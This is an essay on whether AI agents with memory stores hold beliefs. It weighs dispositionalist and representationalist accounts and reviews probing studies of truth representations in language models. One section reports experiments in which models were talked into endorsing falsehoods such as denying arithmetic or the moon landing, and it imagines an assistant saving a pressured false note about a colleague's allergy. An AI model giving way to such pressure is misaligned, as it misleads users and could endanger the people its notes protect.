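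If particular representations cause our acts, as the strong form of representationalism holds, then some exact subset of the billion representations got Cynthia off the couch. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be absurd to look for that subset. We don't expect a single sentence to state the exact cause of the First World War, and if a friend said that Cynthia thinks there's beer in the fridge, nobody would use a brain scanner to correct them.

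The assistant has far fewer candidates. Suppose its store contains two notes, the usual one about Maria's shellfish allergy and "Maria can't eat prawns". If the log for a booking lists only the prawn note, the shellfish note played no part. It would not be absurd here either to correct a colleague who said that the assistant avoided prawns because it knew about the shellfish allergy. The mistake matters because, with only the prawn note retrieved, the assistant might have ordered oysters.

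The log is less helpful when the retriever returns both notes. Suppose engineers run one booking 100 times with each combination and get these (invented) results.

| Notes in the store | Warns the restaurant |
|---|---|
| Both | 100 of 100 |
| Shellfish note only | 98 of 100 |
| Prawn note only | 96 of 100 |
| Neither | 0 of 100 |

Deleting either note alone makes almost no difference. Under the test used so far, an agent acts on a note only if the note makes the difference to what it does. The assistant therefore acts on neither note, although it plainly acts on the pair. The engineers could divide the credit using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each note adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The shellfish note adds 98 warnings when it comes first and 4 when it comes second, an average of 51. The prawn note adds 96 and 2, an average of 49. This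 divides the credit fairly, but it doesn't identify which note caused a particular warning.

The original problem arises again inside the model. The model turns the sentence it reads into patterns of numerical activity, and the warning might depend on a pattern that represents Maria's allergy, one that represents a danger to some guest, or one that no English sentence captures. Deleting the note removes all of these together, so it doesn't show which one the warning depends on. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, suspects that human minds are also like this, and compares them to deep learning systems whose internal workings are almost uninterpretable.

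### Which beliefs does a mind store?

Cynthia also seems to believe that she has fewer than 100 beers, fewer than 101, fewer than 102 and so on without end. She can't have stored all of these separately, so representationalists distinguish core beliefs, which the mind stores, from tacit beliefs, which follow quickly from the core ones. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* describes several difficulties with this distinction.

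One objection to representationalism is that stored beliefs would be a tiny minority, since storing even 1% of Cynthia's billion beliefs about the beer in the fridge would take ten million representations. Another is that if people tacitly believe whatever follows from what they store, they believe too much. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a person with two contradictory representations might tacitly believe everything. There is also no evidence about which beliefs are stored. Cynthia may have stored that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in it, both, or neither. Timing her answers might not settle this, because some sentences take longer to understand.

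Philosophers also disagree about how quickly a tacit belief has to follow from what a person already believes. Schwitzgebel denies that most people believe 112 is not divisible by 3 before they do the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998) gives 13,652 / 4 = 3,413 as an example of something a person could always have believed without ever thinking of it.

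Listing the contents of the store removes the difficulty about evidence, at least for facts that the agent keeps there. If the files contain the note about the shellfish allergy but nothing about prawns, the agent's belief about the allergy is core, and its belief that prawns are dangerous is at best tacit.

The distinction matters in practice for agents, although Schwitzgebel says it has no practical importance. An agent has to find a premise before it can draw even a trivial consequence from it, and finding the premise can be hard. When a menu mentions only prawns, a simple retriever may miss the shellfish note, even though the model would make the connection at once with the note in view. Storing "Maria can't eat prawns" as a second note gives the search another chance to find a match.

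The other difficulties remain. Most of what the assistant could say about Maria's diet is not stored in any file, so a representationalist still needs a rule for how much of it the assistant believes. The rule is harder to state when the model is fast. The assistant could probably work out in seconds who orders the most soup from a log of 5,000 lunch orders, but it seems wrong to say that it believed the answer all along.

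Many of the premises are also outside the store. To conclude that prawns are dangerous for Maria, the assistant needs the premise that prawns are shellfish, which it learned in training. Listing the files in the store doesn't show whether the model holds that fact as one item, derives it from others, or contains nothing that we could count as an item.

### How does a belief fade?

Schwitzgebel argued in *Gradual Belief Change in Children* (1999) that children are unlikely to make major steps in understanding in an instant, so they must often be in between understanding something and not understanding it. He made a similar claim about belief in general in *In Between* (2001), where he judged representationalism inadequate to explain it. If a representation is either in the mind or not, it is hard to say what a half-held belief could be.

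Representationalists such as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the belief remains while access to it fades. Moore and Botterill discuss someone who is gradually forgetting that an old friend's name was Konstantin. They argue that the name must still be stored, since the person can still recall it when prompted.

In people this is an inference, but in an agent anyone can check it. Take the 2023 scoring rule with the figures from the first example, where the shellfish note had an importance of 0.89 and a relevance of 0.83 to the dinner booking and 0.25 to the project lunch. Suppose that other notes fill the context window unless the shellfish note scores at least 1.80. The rescaled recency it needs is then

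$$1.80-0.89-0.83=0.08 \quad\text{(dinner)}, \qquad 1.80-0.89-0.25=0.66 \quad\text{(lunch)}$$

Raw recency in that store ran from 0.10 to 1.00, so these correspond to raw values of about 0.17 and 0.69. Raw recency is 0.995ᵗ after *t* hours without a retrieval. If the competition stays the same, the note is therefore no longer retrieved for project lunches after about 73 hours, or for dinner bookings after about 350 hours (roughly two weeks). A direct question with a relevance of 1 would always retrieve it.

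The assistant gradually loses the ability to use the note, much as the forgetful friend loses Konstantin's name, but the file doesn't change. So gradual forgetting is not an objection to representationalism about a store.

However, the two pairs of representationalists would describe the result differently. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that people literally believe what they have stored, so for them the belief has not faded. Moore and Botterill think that what someone "really believes" can be vague, and they warn against treating a stored representation as the answer. Their view seems more sensible for the assistant, but it concedes a lot to dispositionalists, who would agree that it is vague how many kinds of request must lead the assistant to the note for it to count as believing what the note says.

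The file can also lose detail over time. Software that condenses old memories might turn "severely allergic to shellfish" into "avoids shellfish" and later into "has dietary restrictions". Each version is still a definite, readable sentence. Inside the model, by contrast, a pattern of activity can be stronger or weaker, so a content might well be partly present.

### The chess program

Dennett's best-known argument that beliefs need no vehicle concerns a chess program. In a 1978 essay he reported a programmer's criticism of a rival program, that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because opponents could expect to chase that queen around the board. But the program contained no statement to that effect, and the tendency resulted from everything else it did.

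Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) by distinguishing the rules a machine follows from the information it works on. A chess program has to represent the positions and moves it is considering in order to compute anything about them. It doesn't need to contain a statement of every rule it follows, and it couldn't, because it would need further rules for applying the stated ones. The program's tendency to bring its queen out early is a by-product of its rules, so it isn't a counterexample to the claim that the beliefs a system reasons with need representations.

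By this distinction, Maria's allergy counts as information, because no general habit would make the assistant avoid shellfish for Maria in particular. Somebody had to tell it about the allergy, and something had to preserve that fact from March to June. The chess program therefore gives no reason to think the assistant could believe she is allergic without any vehicle.

A closer parallel would be an assistant that always books tables for six o'clock, so people say it thinks everyone eats early. An engineer could confirm that none of its stored notes contains that claim. But Dennett's programmer was talking about a program that people could read in full, and nobody can read a language model that way. A search of the store can find a belief's vehicle, but it can't establish that a belief has no vehicle, because the vehicle might be in the model.

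### Aliens and "schmelief"

*Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* describes an alien, Alpha-1, whose internal workings are completely unknown. Alpha-1 has all the usual dispositions of someone who believes there is beer in the fridge. Schwitzgebel thinks these dispositions are enough for us to say it believes this, whatever is going on inside it. In the superficialism paper, he adds the reverse case, a creature built as much like us as possible but with none of the tendencies that go with finding plaid dungarees hideous. He thinks we would say it doesn't find them hideous.

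Developers could build something close to the alien in software. Suppose one assistant has the shellfish note, and a second has no store but has the same fact trained into its model. If the two had the same success rates for all four kinds of request, it would be odd to say that only the first believes Maria is allergic. A representationalist could avoid saying so by counting a state of the second model as another kind of vehicle. But Schwitzgebel objects that if any state counts so long as it produces the right dispositions, the representationalist is really a dispositionalist with a misleading vocabulary. The alternative is to require a particular architecture. This is risky in the case of people, who might turn out not to have that architecture, but not in the case of a store, because engineers designed it.

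Schwitzgebel's remaining argument is about what we want from the word "believe". Suppose your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Another friend, Jordan, behaves, feels and reasons in the same ways but has a different internal architecture, and so only "schmelieves" it. Schwitzgebel points out that we would soon want a third word, say "lululieve", for what the two have in common. That word would be more useful than the other two, and we would use it for new acquaintances. He thinks it is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believe" all along.

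This argument assumes that we care about architecture only because of the behaviour, experiences and inferences it supports. That is nearly always true of people, because nobody can delete a fact from a colleague's memory. But users and developers edit agents' memories all the time. If Maria leaves the company and asks it to erase her medical details, someone has to find out whether they are in a file, which is easy to delete, or in a model's parameters, where removing them is much harder. The argument survives, though, because we can mark this difference by saying that the assistant "has it on file" or "learned it in training", without needing the word "believes".

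Schwitzgebel treats the question as only partly one of usage. In *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he wrote that if scientists ever found the structure people have when they believe, for example, that their daughter is at school, he would abandon dispositionalism that day. He was more guarded by 2022, when he said in the comments on *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* that if Mandelbaum's picture of the mind proved exactly right, there would be stronger scientific reasons to use "belief" for the structures in it. He said this would weaken his own argument but might not destroy it.

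He was looking for a structure that goes with the belief. Engineers can point to the shellfish note, but it doesn't always go with the belief. An assistant whose index has lost the note still has the file but never acts on it, and the assistant with the specially trained model acts on the fact without any file.

### Do stored notes obey the laws of belief?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that dispositionalists cannot explain much of what psychologists have learned about belief. Their own theory, a form of psychofunctionalism, holds that a belief is a relation to a structured mental representation, and that the generalisations scientists discover about how people acquire, store and change beliefs determine what that relation is. On this view, common-sense ideas about belief have no special authority.

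On this theory Geraldine, who denies that her son smokes marijuana but suspects it when he comes home late, has stored both beliefs, and she still holds both while working on a client's account. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also explain why she is so critical of her friend, whose daughter uses drugs. According to dissonance theory, people find conflicts between their beliefs unpleasant and relieve the feeling in whatever way is easiest, and Geraldine does so by judging someone else. Schwitzgebel's account includes her criticism as a realistic detail but doesn't predict it.

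Explanations of this sort are easier to check in an agent. An assistant with only the March note may order the same lunches as one that also has the mistaken May note, but the first needs a better search and the second needs a file corrected. Moore and Botterill complain that dispositionalists neglect such differences when they say only that a person partly matches a stereotype. A dispositionalist could reply that the second assistant would defend its order if challenged, but we would need the log to find out why.

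Whether stored notes follow the generalisations about human belief is a different question. The left column of the table gives findings that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite. The right column gives inferences from how simple stores work, not measurements.

| People | Notes in a simple store |
|---|---|
| After telling others that a dull task was fun, those who got $1 for it rated the task more highly than those who got $20 | A note calling a task dull stays the same, whatever the agent tells people |
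| They avoid information that reflects badly on what they believe | The software saves a conflicting note as readily as any other |
| Evidence against a very firm belief can strengthen it | The note stays as it was, or the agent replaces it |
| A claim they rejected can become more convincing once it is detached from its source | This could happen if a summary omits the source |
| Thinking about something makes it easier to recall and more convincing | Under the 2023 rule, retrieval makes a note easier to retrieve but adds nothing to its content |
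| They draw some simple inferences automatically and unconsciously | A note takes part in no inference until the model reads it |

The first finding comes from a 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith. People who were paid $20 to say that a dull task was fun had a good excuse for lying. Those who were paid $1 did not, but they still thought of themselves as good people, so they came to believe that the task really had been fun. A language model might imitate some of these tendencies because it learned from human writing, but they would then belong to the model and not to the notes.

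If all the generalisations are essential to belief, stored notes are not beliefs, even those the agent retrieves every time. Oddly, it would also follow that an assistant that calmly accepted a correction from Maria was less like a believer than one that clung to its mistake.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum might accept that result, since their theory is about people. Schwitzgebel objects that a science of human architecture is not a general theory of belief, and that ruling out AI belief because the architecture is different ends the inquiry too soon. A psychofunctionalist could look for broader generalisations that cover people and machines, perhaps that beliefs guide action and respond to evidence, but then the unreliable search would matter again.

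### Do beliefs have stereotypes?

Moore and Botterill object to the idea of a dispositional stereotype itself, because how a person acts on a belief depends on everything else they believe and want. Most people who thought a cup contained hemlock would refuse to drink it, but Socrates drank hemlock knowing it would kill him.

Dispositionalists tend to choose examples such as believing that it is raining, where most people share the relevant desire to keep dry. Believing that it is 6.30 a.m. might make one person leap out of bed and another go back to sleep. Believing that Napoleon died on St Helena makes most people do hardly anything except give the right answer if someone asks and they feel like being informative. Moore and Botterill compare explaining a belief by its usual effects to explaining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes by various means of transport.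 They conclude that beliefs are information, and that how people use it depends on their attitudes and situation.

That describes the contents of a store well. An old note about the order in which someone listed three printers has no typical effect. Even the shellfish note's effects depend on the task. If someone asked the assistant to estimate what the company spends on special diets, it could use the note without protecting Maria. Engineers can change the goal while keeping the note fixed, which is the kind of separation Moore and Botterill have in mind.

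The superficialism paper doesn't discuss Moore and Botterill's objection, but it contains a reply. Someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous might wear a pair to repel an unwanted suitor. Schwitzgebel counts the disposition to do this as part of the belief rather than an exception to it. In his view, ordinary speakers can recognise new dispositions of this kind as they come up. He could say the same about one of Moore and Botterill's examples, the person who throws the beer out because they can't bear alcohol in the house. That is how someone would act if they believed the beer was in the fridge and felt that way about alcohol.

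He can also say that the stereotype for an obscure belief includes more than answering questions. A person who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena would be surprised to read in a book that he died in Paris, and would doubt the rest of the book.

This answers the counterexamples, but it doesn't explain how people recognise new dispositions so easily. Presumably they take what the person believes, add what she wants, and work out what she would do. If so, they must understand the content of the belief before they can say which dispositions go with it, much as Moore and Botterill would expect. A dispositionalist can reply that this is how we predict what a believer will do, and that the dispositions are still what make her a believer. Reading the assistant's store can't settle that disagreement, because both sides expect the same behaviour from the same note.

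### Do dispositions explain a missed retrieval?

Suppose Maria asks why the assistant ordered prawns, and a colleague answers that it tends to forget allergies when ordering for a group. That is true, but it may seem only to restate the problem.

McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, distinguishes a disposition from its manifestation, the circumstances in which it shows, and its causal basis. A glass is fragile, it shatters when something strikes it, and some of its properties cause the shattering. The assistant tends to overlook the allergy in group orders, and Friday's order was an occasion for that tendency to show. The tendency's causal basis is some combination of the note's wording, the scoring rule, the competing notes and how the model usually searches.

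Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that the causal basis of a disposition does all the causing. Fragility alone doesn't break a glass, because something has to hit it. Likewise, a disposition to behave in some way causes nothing without a mental event, such as the activation of a representation. They think that a dispositionalist who says the basis of a belief is a set of representations no longer holds a distinctively dispositionalist view. They allow that traits help with prediction, since someone who knows that a person is conscientious won't expect dirty dishes in their sink. But they deny that conscientiousness is one of the parts that interact to produce the behaviour. Schwitzgebel points out, however, that we quite properly say a glass broke because it was fragile.

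The colleague's answer is useful to Maria in the same way, because it implies that the prawns were not a one-off fault and that she had better check next Friday's order. But an engineer needs to know the mechanism. A similar example comes from an experiment with playing cards. People who have to pick out spades and clubs are faster and more accurate than people who have to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although the cards are the same. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that the second group is slower because it represents the task using negations, whereas a dispositionalist can only report that it is slower. The case is even clearer for a simple retriever, which may find a note about "glasses" and miss one about "spectacles". A list of the agent's dispositions would include that difference, but the wording of the note explains it.

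Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that we should accept whatever the best explanations refer to. When the assistant warns a restaurant, the best explanation refers to the note, because the note is one of the causes. That is a good reason to count the note as the vehicle of a belief on those occasions. But in the 85 bad lunches where the search misses the note, the note's content causes nothing. The assistant orders prawns because the retriever ranked other notes higher, or because the model never searched, and neither is a belief about Maria. A dispositionalist can accept that explanation as easily as a representationalist can.

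## What do measurements inside language models show about belief?

Measurements inside language models are good evidence that large models distinguish true statements from false ones as they read, and that this distinction affects what they write. They can't show whether an agent believed a stored note before retrieving it, because an unretrieved note has no effect on the model's internal activity. Researchers have also found signs that models' parameters contain facts that almost never appear in the models' output, so a version of the problem would arise even for an assistant without a store.

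### How a probe works

A language model turns each token of a text into a list of numbers and recalculates that list at each of its layers. These numbers, called activations, last only as long as the computation, whereas the model's parameters, or weights, stay fixed after training.

A probe is a small separate program that predicts something about the text from the activations alone. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim they are considering.

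To build a probe for truth, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false and record the activations **h** as the model reads each one. They then choose a list of numbers **w** and a constant *b* so that

$$\Pr(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}}$$

is high for the true statements and low for the false ones, and test the result on new statements. **w** is a direction in the space of possible activations. The further a statement's activations lie in that direction, the more likely the probe rates the statement to be true.

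A probe might succeed by using information that the model doesn't use. Researchers can check this by editing the activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the experimenters edited the activations for a square, the model's predictions about the next move changed too, so it had been using a representation of the board.

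### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** what the probe reads off should mostly be true, on subjects where we would expect the model to be right.
- **Coherence:** the readings should fit together. If "Paris is in France" gets a high probability, "Paris is not in France" should get a low one, and rewording a sentence should make no difference.
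- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading should work for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

Accuracy isn't enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein took probes that had scored over 80% on common facts and tested them on negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. The probes had apparently picked up a property that only coincided with truth in the original sentences. Many properties do, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. These properties can also be coherent, so adding the second criterion doesn't rule them out.

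Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it and checking whether the model's output changes. In one illustration, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella instead of a newspaper. If shifting the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it recommend the newspaper, that is evidence that the model was using the representation.

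In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the main stream of activations that runs through a model's layers, and on single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was only moderate. Uniformity depended on the probes' training data, since probes trained on varied subjects found directions that worked across subjects. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard think the results support attributing beliefs to language models on some standard accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays.

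Other work suggests why the last two criteria are harder to meet. Dies and colleagues found that their probes' readings seldom agreed exactly with the formal theory of probability they tested, but agreed closely enough for the theory to be useful. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a model can contain one direction that marks truth in every domain, others that do so in several, and others that do so in only one. A probe trained on one subject may pick up a mixture of these directions, so one trained on the locations of cities could give misleading results for a note about an allergy.

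Friedman and Duede (2026) object in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that attempts to match internal states to beliefs are too fragile, and that interpreting models should start from their behaviour. The failure of the early probes supports their objection. But the criterion of use already involves behaviour, and it is one of the two criteria on which large models did best.

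### Facts that a model almost never produces

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether models know more than they express. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book or who someone's spouse is. The models had to answer from what they had learned in training.

For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it never came up. They then scored every candidate answer in several ways. Some scores used only the model's output probabilities, for example how likely it was to write the answer, or to reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. Another score came from a probe, which read the model's activations as it processed the question and the candidate together. They measured knowledge of a fact, according to a scoring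 method *S*, by how often the method put a right answer above a wrong one:

$$K=\frac{\text{number of right–wrong pairs with } S(\text{right})>S(\text{wrong})}{\text{number of right–wrong pairs}}$$

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Google's Gemma model had six candidate answers, of which two, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", were right, so there were eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

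| Scoring method | Top answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of calling the answer true | BMW Group and Volvo Buses (tied) | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

Across the three models, the probe's *K* was on average 40% higher than the best score based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mostly because Llama was good at judging answers when asked whether they were true. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A model with a 0.3% chance of giving an answer on each attempt would fail to give it in 1,000 attempts only about 5% of the time, so most of these answers are probably much harder to elicit than the shellfish note,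 which the office assistant uses in 15% of project lunches.

This looks like unretrieved content in the model's parameters. The model learned something in training that lets it tell the right answer from the wrong ones, but it doesn't produce that answer when asked the question. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The cue may matter here too, since some of the missing answers might have appeared if the question had been phrased differently. Their definition of knowledge covers every phrasing of a question, but they tested only one to save computing time.

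The comparison with a stored note is limited because researchers apply the probe after supplying the correct answer, which is like pasting the shellfish note into the context window and watching what the model does with it. The result shows that the model can recognise the answer, but not that it represented the answer beforehand. Ranking an answer first is also weaker than accepting it. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 47% chance of being correct and "Volvo" only 8%, yet this counts as perfect knowledge because the wrong answers scored even lower.

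An interpretivist should deny that Gemma believes Volvo makes the B58. If we attributed that belief to Gemma, we would expect it to answer "Volvo", but its most likely answer is "BMW", with a probability of 76%.

On Schwitzgebel's account, the case resembles the last stage of forgetting a telephone number, when a person can only pick it out from a list. Gemma can't quite do that, since it called "BMW Group" true as readily as "Volvo Buses". It has few of the relevant dispositions, so it is close to not believing. Llama has more of them for the facts it can recognise when asked, so those cases are better examples of in-between belief.

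Representationalists who separate storage from access, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do, could say that Gemma has the belief but can hardly access it. But they can't point to a file that contains it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's standing representations would be in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations. The probe detects only occurrent representations, and the ability to form the right activations once someone supplies the answer might be only what Frise calls a potential to represent. Checking whether the weights contain a fact is also much harder than checking a file, because the fact would be spread over billions of parameters.

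### Do models hold on to basic truths?

On most accounts, a belief should also last until there is a reason to change it. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to argue models out of five basic truths: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the earth is not flat, that evolution is true, that the Apollo moon landing was real, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They chose these because much else depends on them, although Madrid's status is the least central. People tend to keep such core beliefs even when they can't answer an argument against them.

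The researchers' messages offered no evidence against the truths. Some appealed to friendship and trust. Others argued that the model only repeats its training data and so knows nothing, exploited its earlier concessions, or criticised its style of arguing. The researchers counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement, but not if it only admitted that it wasn't certain.

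Appeals to the relationship were enough to make all eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, give way, typically within three to eight turns. The eight successors tested in February 2026 were more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended one conversation rather than deny that 2 + 2 = 4, and Gemini 3 Pro said that evolution was false but later took it back.

In an earlier report of these tests, Sokol and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and two Claude models stuck to all five truths, while the smaller GPT-5-mini gave up all five. But when they gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality, its confidence in the moon landing eventually fell to 50%. By pressing the models harder on how they argued and what they could claim to know, the researchers eventually got all the newer ones to give way too.

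Sokol and colleagues conclude that these truths did not function as core beliefs under the conditions they tested. They recorded whether a model gave way at least once in five attempts, not how often, and they didn't test people in the same conversations.

Ordinary belief requires less. People readily stop believing that a friend lives in Germany when someone tells them the friend has moved, and the assistant ought to be equally ready to update its note if Maria says that her allergy was a misdiagnosis. Schwitzgebel's condition for belief* is that the dispositions stay fairly stable unless there is new evidence. The failures count against the models by that standard, since there was no new evidence, but not heavily, because few users will spend 20 turns trying to manipulate an assistant into denying arithmetic. Milder influences matter more in an office. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in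 *Illusions of Confidence?*, found that mild interference from the context can change a model's answers even on facts it had answered with perfect consistency. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that prompts and long dialogues also shifted the opinions eight current models stated on matters such as whether the world is safe.

A model that says the earth is flat may only be playing along. Sokol and colleagues suggest probing its internal representations at the moment it concedes the claim. If the probe still classified the claim as false, the model would have changed its answer but not what it represented as true.

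A store could make such lapses more serious. A plain model's parameters don't change during a conversation, so the next user gets the original answer. But if someone pressed the office assistant into agreeing that Maria has no allergy, it might save that as a note and act on it for months.

### Representations without settled dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have robust internal representations but that it is an open question whether they have robust dispositions to act. They consider five conditions that philosophers have placed on representations:

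- They carry information about the world.
- They cause behaviour.
- They support ordinary patterns of reasoning.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- They result from some process of selection.

They think models meet all five. For instance, one model's activations for place names were arranged so that a probe could recover a recognisable map of the world, and training is a selective process because it keeps changes that improve predictions.

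On nearly every theory, belief also requires suitable behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. One reason for doubt is that a plain language model only produces text. The way models play games suggests that they can form and carry out plans, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't consider this evidence decisive.

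More recent results make such dispositions seem more likely, at least in the most capable models. Smolin and Wilder also used a model's inferred degree of belief to predict its decisions when they presented the choice in a way their method had not been fitted to, or in a different subject area. These predictions remained accurate for the most capable models but were much worse for weaker ones. The main doubt about the office assistant's disposition to protect Maria concerns its search.

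Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss Grace Helton's argument that a state is a belief only if it can change in response to strong counterevidence. Facts in a model's frozen parameters would fail this test, although the temporary states that arise in conversation could pass. A stored note can also pass, because the assistant can correct it and keep the correction. If Helton is right, the shellfish note is a better candidate for a standing belief than anything the model learned in training.

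### What a probe could settle about the note

Researchers could use a probe to test whether the model accepts the shellfish note when reading it. They would put the note in the context window, add the sentence "Maria can safely eat prawns", and check whether the probe scored that sentence as less likely to be true than without the note. They could do the same with the murder-mystery script in which a character named Oliver is allergic to nuts. If the script changed the probe's reading for a real colleague named Oliver as much as the note changed it for Maria, the model would be failing to separate fact from fiction. They could also shift the activations and see whether the assistant stopped warning restaurants.

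Anyone using a probe to look for beliefs in a model would have to check what it detects. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* (2026) examined how three models keep track of what is true and what someone believes. The models seem to represent both in the same internal format, and a separate mechanism selects the one needed to answer a question. Transferring the pattern from one to the other moved the models' answers 87% to 95% of the way toward the answer that matched the transferred pattern. A probe that read only this shared pattern might therefore give the same result for "Maria is allergic" and "Tom thinks Maria is allergic".

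The wording of a note could also affect whether the model accepts it. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested 16 models on differently worded statements of belief about general knowledge and found that some wordings persuaded the models more consistently than others. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were less likely to accept the text in their context. These effects matter most when a note contradicts something the model learned in training, and the note about Maria does not.

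A probe would be especially useful when the note is in the context window and the assistant orders prawns anyway, because two different failures could look the same without one. If the model represented "Maria can safely eat prawns" as true, it had not incorporated the note. If it represented the sentence as false, it had incorporated the note but did not apply it to the order.

When the search misses the note, however, a probe cannot detect it. A model's activations depend only on its parameters and the text in its context window, so if that text is the same, any probe gives the same reading whether or not the note is in the store.

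If the believer is the whole agent, a measurement inside the language model covers only one part of it. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief apply to a model at a single time. They leave open what belief over time requires, and expect the question to matter more as models acquire persistent memory. To learn what an agent is disposed to do with a stored note between retrievals, researchers still have to compare its behaviour with and without the note.
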